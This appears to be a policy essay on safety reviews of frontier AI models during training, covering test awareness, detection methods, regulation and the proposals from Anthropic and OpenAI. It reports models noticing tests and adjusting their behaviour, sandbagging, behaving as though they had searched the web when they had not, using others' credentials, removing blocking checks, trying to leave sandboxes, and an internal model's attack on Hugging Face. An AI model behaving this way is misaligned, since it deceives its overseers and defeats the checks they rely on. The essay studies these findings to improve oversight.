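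However, a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming, 1.2% of those from tests for reward hacking, and none from capability tests. Test awareness is therefore probably a bigger problem for reviewers assessing whether a model would attack a computer than for those assessing whether it could.

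This kind of reasoning can develop during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's reinforcement learning that took place before any safety training and was meant only to make the model more capable. During that period, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model reasoned about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on those tests. In the log-falsification task, the model increasingly considered who might be checking its work but wrote about as much as before, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

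Searching for telltale words is an unreliable way to measure the trend. The model came to use "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers found these terms only by reading extensively by hand. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated awareness of being tested as a lower bound, since a model may recognize a test without saying so.

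A fall in stated awareness is therefore ambiguous, because the newer model may notice fewer tests or may mention fewer of those it notices. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

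#### Does it make models look safer?

In December 2026, OpenAI described a study in which two of its researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

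The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

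The study is small, and the researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately. Still, it shows that the error can go either way, so a reviewer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a bit worse than it looks. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. This is fairly encouraging for a review that compares a checkpoint with its predecessor, as long as the two are about equally likely to recognize the test, which might not be true after a rise like o3's.

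Evaluators disagree about how worrying this is. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. It also noted minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Both could be right, since a model can cause an accident without any long-term goal, as happened in the break-ins of 2026.

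#### More realistic tests

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the clues by simulating a launch. They took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, deleted its last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. The copies of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. For kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after launch, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts did so in seven.

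Williams and colleagues also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. They predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system.

The method suits reviews shortly before launch better than reviews in the middle of training. A model fresh from pretraining can't hold a normal conversation, and old conversations with customers don't show what a model will do with access to a research cluster. For internal deployment, a developer can start from its own employees' sessions instead, as OpenAI did for programming work. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a similar approach, in which the institute simulates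 how a model might behave while helping with safety research inside an AI company.

More capable models detect smaller inconsistencies in test environments. OpenAI warns that one generation of models may easily detect that an environment is artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. The same could presumably happen between an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model.

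### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do worse on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. How much this distorts the result depends on how many answers the model spoils. If a model could answer 80% of the questions correctly but deliberately got one in ten of those wrong, it would score 72%. That could hide the fact that it had narrowly crossed a threshold, but not a large jump in ability. A model that failed every dangerous question could hide the ability completely.

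To study detection, researchers build models with a known hidden ability. In a password-locked model, the ability appears only when the prompt contains the password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering hidden reasoning ability in eleven such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by altering their internal activity while they ran. This method worked as well as further training and left the weights unchanged, which would be convenient during a review because testers wouldn't have to create another dangerous version of the model.

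These results may be too optimistic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a password lock may be easier to break than underperformance arising from a model's own goals or reasoning. In that study, one team tried to identify which of ten test models were sandbagging, but ten is too few to estimate how often the methods would work. The researchers also developed several promising techniques only after they knew which models were sandbagging.

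One advantage developers have during training is that they can compare a series of checkpoints. If a model's scores on dangerous tasks suddenly fall while its scores on closely related harmless tasks keep rising, someone should find out why. This comparison would miss a model that had deliberately underperformed on the dangerous tasks from the start, or one that underperformed on both kinds of task.

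### Easy tests and stand-ins

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. In a safety review, a saturated test can show only that a model has passed a fairly low bar, not how far it is from posing a real danger.

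Benchmarks that experts put together took longer to saturate, but keeping the questions private made no difference. Privacy is still useful because a model may score well simply because the questions were in its training data. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic recommends new and varied questions for this reason. Experts need time to write such questions. A test that is hard enough for the final checkpoint may also be useless for an early one, which would get nearly everything wrong, so a review during training needs questions across the whole range of difficulty.

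No responsible evaluator would let a volunteer try to make a nerve agent or a contagious virus, however much time was available. Evaluators use harmless substitutes instead, such as the virus in the trial with beginners or questions on related chemistry. A substitute can be easier than the real task, for instance because the researchers provide a laboratory, or harder, because the volunteers have less time and motivation than an attacker.

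It is also unclear what score on a substitute test should count as dangerous. In a small chemistry experiment, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* set the thresholds at 60% of questions answered correctly and 20% of dangerous requests fulfilled, but it describes both figures as arbitrary. More realistic practical exercises with harmless materials would help, but too few real attacks have occurred to calibrate them.

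Substitute tests are much better for cyber attacks than for chemical or biological ones, because a tester can copy real software onto an isolated machine and see whether the model breaks in. The main thing missing is an active defender.

Weapons risks are also hard to assess because governments classify much of what they know about past programs and current threats. Without that knowledge, a company's biologist might be alarmed by an idea that a state tried and abandoned decades ago, or overlook an ordinary-looking answer that solves a real attacker's main problem. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that government institutes test versions of the model that lack safeguards, under strict security. Officials with clearance could then compare the model's answers with classified information, but they might not be able to explain their verdict to the company's engineers, and outsiders would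 have to trust it.

### The danger of the test itself

The break-ins during evaluations have made developers more careful, which limits what they can measure. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection. Both precautions make sense, but developers can't test how well a model would attack over the internet without giving it access.

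Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma for software work. Testers can rarely rebuild every outside system that a model might use, and connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage they are trying to predict. The researchers instead have a second model write the response that each tool would have given. At first, when a third model was asked to pick the real session, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the second model more help, such as a copy of the code and records of earlier responses.

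That is impressive for everyday programming, but less useful for measuring how well a model finds unknown flaws. A simulated server has only the flaws that the simulating model includes. Testers have to let a checkpoint try real software to find out whether it can discover a new flaw there, and the isolation around that software may contain unknown flaws too. They can start with weaker versions of the model and more restricted tools, then stop as soon as they have enough evidence to require stronger protections, without needing to find out exactly how far above the threshold the model is.

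### Rare failures

Suppose a model behaves properly in ten test runs. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so at 95% confidence the model could still fail in up to about a quarter of its runs. For n clean runs, the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

with the approximation good for n above about 30.

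| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures to expect at that rate in 10,000 later runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

The last column matters because developers use models at a very large scale before launch. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Even if 300 earlier runs had all been clean, there could still have been hundreds of failures in that test.

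Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several exchanges and at least 1,000 for simple ones. Those sizes are reasonable for measuring common behavior but too small to detect rare failures reliably. Anthropic's own search found real break-ins in about one run in 23,500, and ruling out a rate that high would take roughly 70,000 clean runs. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including.

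Rare successes matter in capability tests too. If a model succeeds in only 5% of its attempts at an attack, an attacker who can try 50 times without being caught has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula is optimistic in two ways. Results from running one task 300 times apply mainly to that task, which is why Anthropic asks for distinct items. The runs may also influence each other, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, and testing agents one at a time would not have measured that influence. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become noisier as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents.

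Searching for failures is more efficient than waiting for them. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to look for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents change the task after each attempt, and have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary work. Testers can also include more high-risk situations and then adjust the estimate for how often those situations really occur, as Williams and colleagues suggest, but they first have to know which situations are risky.

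### Several tests or one late test?

Repeating a test helps only if its mistakes vary from one run to the next. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If every miss is due to chance, three tests will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if half of the misses come from the method itself, perhaps because no question requires the relevant skill, three tests will all miss it about 15.5% of the time, and more repeats will never bring this below 15%. Poor elicitation, saturated benchmarks and bad substitutes mostly cause errors that come from the method.

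A series of tests shows change much better than a single test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw the rise from 2% to 20.6% by comparing checkpoints, while a single late test would have shown only the higher figure. Testing an early checkpoint may also measure its behavior more accurately, since it recognizes fewer tests. But o3's misbehavior rate on at least one task ended close to where it started, so growing awareness didn't obviously make the model look better.

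Training produces more evidence than any separate test can. OpenAI's monitors flag possible misbehavior throughout reinforcement learning, and OpenAI uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. In a million training attempts, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts should appear about ten times. The monitors can miss misbehavior, and a developer learns only about situations that its training tasks include. But capability tests have different errors, so a developer learns more from combining the two kinds of evidence than from repeating either one.

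Frequent testing can also make a test less reliable. If the training team sees a bad result, changes the training and reruns the test, it will gradually select a model that passes, whether or not the underlying problem is gone. Schoen and Nitishinskaya worry that a developer could do this by turning misbehavior it has caught into new tests and training until the scores improve, which would favor models that reason about who is watching.

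A developer could reduce this danger by keeping some tests from the training team until the end, preferably tests written by outside specialists. These would provide evidence that the earlier tests could not, but only once. After the team changes the model in response to the results, the developer will need new questions.

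## Who should review models before launch, and what do the rules require?

Until recently, each developer decided whether to review a model during training, what to test, and whether to act on the result. Legislators have begun to take over some of these decisions, but most of their rules apply mainly at launch.

| Rule | Legal force | During training | Internal use | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
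| US executive order of 2023 | Binding until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Companies had to report planned and current training of the largest models, their security measures and their test results | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers must notify the European Commission once they know a model will reach the computing threshold, and must assess risks from its development | Doubtful for models that never reach the European market | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
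| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act | Lighter tests at trigger points chosen in advance | Included for models on their way to the European market | A full report on the model's risks |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights | Large developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | A public report on the model |
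| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Largely follows California | Largely follows California | Largely follows California |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Developers may ask whether a model falls under the order | No duty | Government access for up to 30 days beforehand |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Possibly, through internal controls and outside auditors | Possibly, by the same means | Possibly, by the same means |

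The 2023 executive order applied earliest in a model's life. Linklaters' legal briefing *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* (2026) describes the 2023 order's duties as testing and reporting requirements. A company that planned to train a very large model had to tell the federal government and explain how it would protect the training process. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold could have covered some specialized biology models that are far too small for most other rules. The order did not give the government the power to stop a training run.

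The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general models that pose systemic risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Developers of these models must assess risks from development as well as use, and protect the models' weights. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The developer of a model intended for European customers would have to show at launch that it had managed the risks from development. OpenAI never meant to release Internal Model 1, which attacked Hugging Face, so most of these duties would probably not have applied to it.

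Companies that sign the code of practice promise to run lighter evaluations at trigger points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or development enters a new stage. They also promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is close to a review during training, except that the company judges the risks itself.

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. But developers have to report stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, when it may be much too late to warn anyone. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what two hours of training cost in a 90-day, $1 billion run.

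Compliance may also be superficial. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will prepare one document for the law and another for its real decisions. That is a little harsh, since a company may want its voluntary policy to go further than the law, but having two documents does make the legal one a poor guide to what the company will do.

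Fixed computing thresholds also become less effective over time. If better algorithms keep halving the computation needed for training every eight months, as they did until 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a tenth as many after about 27 months. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold.

None of these rules gives a public authority clear power to stop a training run. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, consider this a new policy problem because the summer's attacks happened before anyone outside the companies had access to the models. They want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based protocols for AI research. Such protocols would suit cyber risks well, since most of the accidents in 2026 called for better containment of an experiment. They would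 do less to prevent the theft of a model with dangerous biological knowledge, unless they also covered security.

### The American arrangement for testing before launch

The executive order of June 2026 created the closest thing the United States has to a national review of advanced models. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says this access comes before the model goes to "trusted partners", the organizations selected to use it early.

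eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that developers may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. The order therefore allows this early contact but doesn't require it. It also rules out any mandatory license for developing or releasing a model, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

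Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft of the order had allowed 90 days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so 30 calendar days leave almost no time to fix a problem and test again.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could greatly help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify as a covered frontier model, so this arrangement does very little about chemical and biological risks. Other government testing may fill part of the gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, Cyprus Mail reports.

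The White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its testing framework. A Semafor columnist concedes that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. But he thinks there isn't much to hide yet, and that the arrangement's real value is giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defense.

That defense of secrecy is also a reason for caution, because an intelligence agency that learns a model has found a new way to break into computer systems may want to use it, while the public would want the flaw fixed. Publishing test questions on weapons would be dangerous, but the government could publish how long a review took, which hazards it covered, and whether the developer had to change anything.

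### Three possible reviewers

The developer, a government body, or an outside assessor working inside the company could carry out a review during training.

| | Developer | Government body | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Potentially close to an employee's, but the company decides |
| Expertise | Knows the model and its training best; may lack classified knowledge of weapons | Can use classified knowledge; may know little about a particular training run | Strong in testing and alignment; weaker on secret weapons programs |
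| Independence | Weak, because delay costs the company money | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Partial, because the company grants the access |
| Power to stop work | Immediate | Legally limited today | None, unless a law or contract provides it |

#### The developer

Only the developer can watch every training run and stop one within minutes, so it will have to do much of the review work under any system. But it has a financial interest in avoiding delays, and the companies' own policies give them plenty of discretion to act on that interest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that most of these policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so if every company became a little less careful,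 none would appear to have lowered its standards.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which name the leaders who can veto a training run, are an improvement, but all of those leaders work for the company.

#### A government body

Classified knowledge gives government reviewers a bigger advantage in assessing chemical and biological risks than in assessing cyber risks, because developers can test cyber risks on real software.

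Governments can sometimes restrict a model without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite two legal scholars who consider such presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules.

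The episode shows that an administration can act quickly when it wants to. But it is a bad example for reviews during training, because a developer would not know which result might lead to a halt and would have a strong reason to keep worrying results to itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants CAISI to develop mandatory requirements and the government to withhold contracts from companies whose models fail, according to Cyprus Mail. The rules would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Withholding contracts would put pressure on companies that sell to the armed forces, but not on those that sell only to consumers. The screening would also take place before public release, so it wouldn't cover most of the period in which a model could be stolen or escape.

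Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body instead, modeled on FINRA, which oversees American securities dealers. Such a body could probably hire experts faster than a ministry. But it would need very good safeguards against its own members, because the few leading AI companies would all benefit from lenient rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency that enforces safety testing.

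#### Embedded assessors

Dario Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators with continuing "employee-like access". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* says the evaluators would verify safety practices, investigate and report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic planned to give them desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian news report *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

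OpenAI made the same commitment. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which builds tools for examining models' behavior) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). The checkpoint access that ITPro described is much more than an outside tester usually gets in the last week before launch.

Mowshowitz welcomes these commitments but thinks the companies haven't fully kept them. He writes that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, and that full access turns out to be expensive and annoying. Each assessor is one more insider who could leak a training technique or whose account a hacker could take over. But a few more people add little to that risk at a company with thousands of employees, and the company can vet them as it vets its own staff. The risk would justify strict rules about what assessors may take out of the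 building, but it is a weaker reason to keep them from seeing training records.

Access to those records matters most for cyber risks, because OpenAI's records contained warnings before the Hugging Face attack. But spotting a warning helps only if the people in charge learn how significant it is, which didn't happen at OpenAI in May. An assessor therefore needs a guaranteed way to reach senior management, and preferably a regulator too, without going through the team that runs the training.

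Anthropic invited researchers from METR to examine internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. They attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Outside reviewers couldn't have learned this by testing a finished model, and the pace of improvement bears directly on how often a developer should schedule reviews.

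A company can withdraw its invitation to an outside assessor, so an assessor who depends on the company for access, and perhaps for payment, may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding. A law could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing assessors access and the right to report to the government, and by letting a public body choose the assessor.

A sensible arrangement would be for the developer to run the tests, embedded assessors to check them and read the training records, and a government body to decide disputed cases. Officials with classified knowledge would play a larger part in reviewing chemical and biological risks. If a sandbox may be failing, the decision has to be much faster, so the developer should stop first and explain afterwards.

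### The proposals of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each published a proposal that would extend safety requirements to models before launch. The proposals differ greatly in how a government would take part.

#### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei compared AI models to airplanes and proposed regulation like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, under which authorities could block or reverse a model's release. His November outline of federal legislation would also let authorities block training. The airplane comparison arguably supports this extension, because in the United States a manufacturer needs permission even to test-fly a prototype.

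The outline applies to companies whose models are at or near the most advanced level. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account, describes its five principles:

- Developers would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before launch. They would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use under a defined procedure.
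- Independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could block training or deployment when a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national-security risks, and would include attempts to break the protection of weights and algorithmic secrets. Developers could give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it. The summary doesn't mention chemical weapons, which is consistent with the weaker evidence for them, although they would presumably fall under national security.

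The assessment before training would come early enough to influence data filtering and security, but it would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities. A regulator could block a training run because the company's security was poor, which inspectors can check. It would have a much weaker case for blocking a run only because it expected the model to have a dangerous ability, and the company would probably challenge that forecast in court.

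Two of the principles let authorities stop work. One requires them to judge that a particular model poses an unacceptable risk. Under the other, which uses capability thresholds, the developer knows in advance which protections it needs at each level. Thresholds would be more predictable and harder to use against a politically unpopular company, so they seem the better basis for routine decisions, with the broader power to act on unacceptable risk held in reserve for dangers nobody foresaw.

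The 60-day waiting period is aimed mainly at AI that improves itself, but it would also leave time for slower tests. It is more than twice as long as a standard independent evaluation and slightly longer than the eight-week laboratory trial with beginners. Anthropic's own trial period is only 14 days. Staff could still use the model for other work during the wait, so the rule would do little to stop an employee who asked it for help with a weapon.

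Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had accepted that a federal law could override state rules on the specific safety functions the law covered. Both positions leave states free to act on subjects such as child safety, but Amodei's November position would also let a state demand stricter tests for biological risks.

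Amodei thinks voluntary promises are not enough. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says he praised the White House Accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments.

#### OpenAI's capability limits

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building a system beyond each successive limit. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and human abilities grew.

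According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A model that always gave the correct token one chance in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better.

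Measuring perplexity at every checkpoint takes little compute, which makes it attractive for reviews during training. But companies divide text into tokens differently, and this alone changes the perplexity. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each giving it a natural log probability of −200. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their models' perplexities will be about 7.4 and 4.7. Measuring per character would solve this problem, but the choice of text would still affect the comparison.

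According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

Perplexity may hardly change during reinforcement learning, so it can miss the gains from reasoning, which is a serious drawback when monitoring cyber risks. A rule based mainly on perplexity could allow a run to continue while the danger was growing fastest. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations, which would have to detect most of these gains.

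The focus on monitoring also suits some hazards better than others. It would help with a model that attacks computers by itself, and perhaps with an employee who misuses a model. It would not help if a thief ran a stolen copy elsewhere, because the thief would leave out the monitoring.

OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It says its pause in September was costly because it didn't know whether competitors applied comparable standards. That is a good argument for common rules, but a purely voluntary standard would leave the same uncertainty. Amodei's outline is more useful on enforcement because it identifies who could refuse approval.

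### Objections

#### Approval for dangerous work

Westover's doubts about safety cases apply to government reviews too. He and Nathan Sheffield, both of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expect case-by-case regulation to fail. Common Dreams (2026) reports that it could even become "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as before with official approval.

Their objection depends on how many dangerous runs the reviews miss and how people react to approval. If ten of 100 planned training runs are dangerous and reviewers stop seven of them, three continue. The reviews then make matters worse only if approval makes each of those three more than 3.3 times as harmful as it would have been without approval, perhaps because the company relaxes its containment. If reviewers stop only one of the ten, nine continue, and an increase in harm of just over 11% per run is enough.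 Some false assurance is therefore acceptable if tests catch most dangerous models, but it is a very serious concern if they catch almost none.

Different parts of a review belong at different points on this scale. Containment is much easier to check than a model's future behavior, so a regulator should probably be willing to block a run for bad containment but shouldn't certify good behavior. It could say that it found no reason to stop the run, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model is safe.

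Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed the rules. This would give them a reason to stay careful after approval. Liability has limits, however, because a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims may never learn that the attacker used a stolen model.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, is slightly more favorable to risk assessment in principle. It says a well-implemented system would be ideal, since companies could advance when they had a strong safety case. But it argues that such a system is less robust against an incompetent or malicious government, because risk assessment is subjective. Its alternatives include requirements on how companies allocate computing power, which officials could check more easily than a judgment about danger.

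#### Large companies and their friends

Some critics expect regulation to protect the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that developers with "armies of lawyers" would get to write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI, but not how to control the officials who could switch it off.

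The concern about competition is reasonable because much of a review costs the same whatever the size of the company. A $10 million review would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10% to that of a $100 million run. Exempting smaller companies helps them at first, but a successful one would face the full requirements just as it began to challenge the leaders. Public funding for tests, or a shared test facility, would reduce this disadvantage. An exemption based on revenue alone would be risky, since a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything.

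Le Pogam's point about officials is a good argument for fixed criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal. June's informal restrictions had none of these protections, so refusing to legislate doesn't keep officials out of these decisions.

Hot Air makes the harsher accusation that Amodei's system would put his associates in charge of the industry, because Anthropic and its circle have financial and personal ties to many safety organizations. The article is openly partisan, but in such a small field it is fair to ask who pays the evaluators. METR has criticized Anthropic's safety assessments in print, so access to a company doesn't necessarily make an evaluator compliant. A government that licensed evaluators could require them to disclose such ties, and could pay them from a levy on the whole industry so that no company chose or paid its own evaluator.

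#### Rivals abroad and open models

InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up roughly 12 to 23% of an American lead of six to twelve months.

Amodei replies that the United States can combine domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips and manufacturing equipment, limits on remote access to data centers, and better protection of model weights. According to The National, he supports three bills in Congress on chips and equipment. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

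The strength of this objection depends on what the review requires. Testing a checkpoint while training continues takes little time, so it would hardly affect the race. Inspecting the security of the weights could even help, because a rival could catch up quickly by stealing an American model. The objection is strongest against long compulsory pauses, particularly if a government orders them on weak evidence.

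Developers who publish their weights pose a harder problem. An American law could require American developers to assess risks before training, but it couldn't bind foreign ones. If foreign open models soon reached the same biological ability, blocking an American model would only give people some time to improve defenses. A regulator would therefore have to compare each new model with those that anyone can already download.

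#### Anthropic's lobbying

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will work for them. In posts quoted by Common Dreams, he says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

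That condition would have made reviews during training almost useless, because a checkpoint with dangerous biological knowledge is rarely about to cause a catastrophe. The danger is that someone may steal it months later, when no official can prevent the harm.

Bullock says Anthropic explains its support for the bill as a mistake, but he doesn't find that plausible. Amodei has since promised to make legislation along the lines of his essay one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

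The contradiction between the company's lobbying and its chief executive's essays is a reason to distrust its promises, but it doesn't make the proposals worse. If anything, it strengthens the case for making the proposals law, since the company may also depart from its voluntary commitments.

#### A ban instead of reviews

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think that slowing down isn't enough. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, doesn't go as far in his published comments, but he considers Amodei's waiting periods too short and says that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

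Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Mowshowitz points out that this doesn't answer the important question of whether Amodei would favor a pause that included every country.

For chemical, biological and cyber risks, the temporary pause would matter more than the permanent ban, because a model well short of superintelligence could help a trained team with a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. A pause would stop new models in the United States from gaining such abilities, but the weights of existing models would still need protection against thieves and careless staff.

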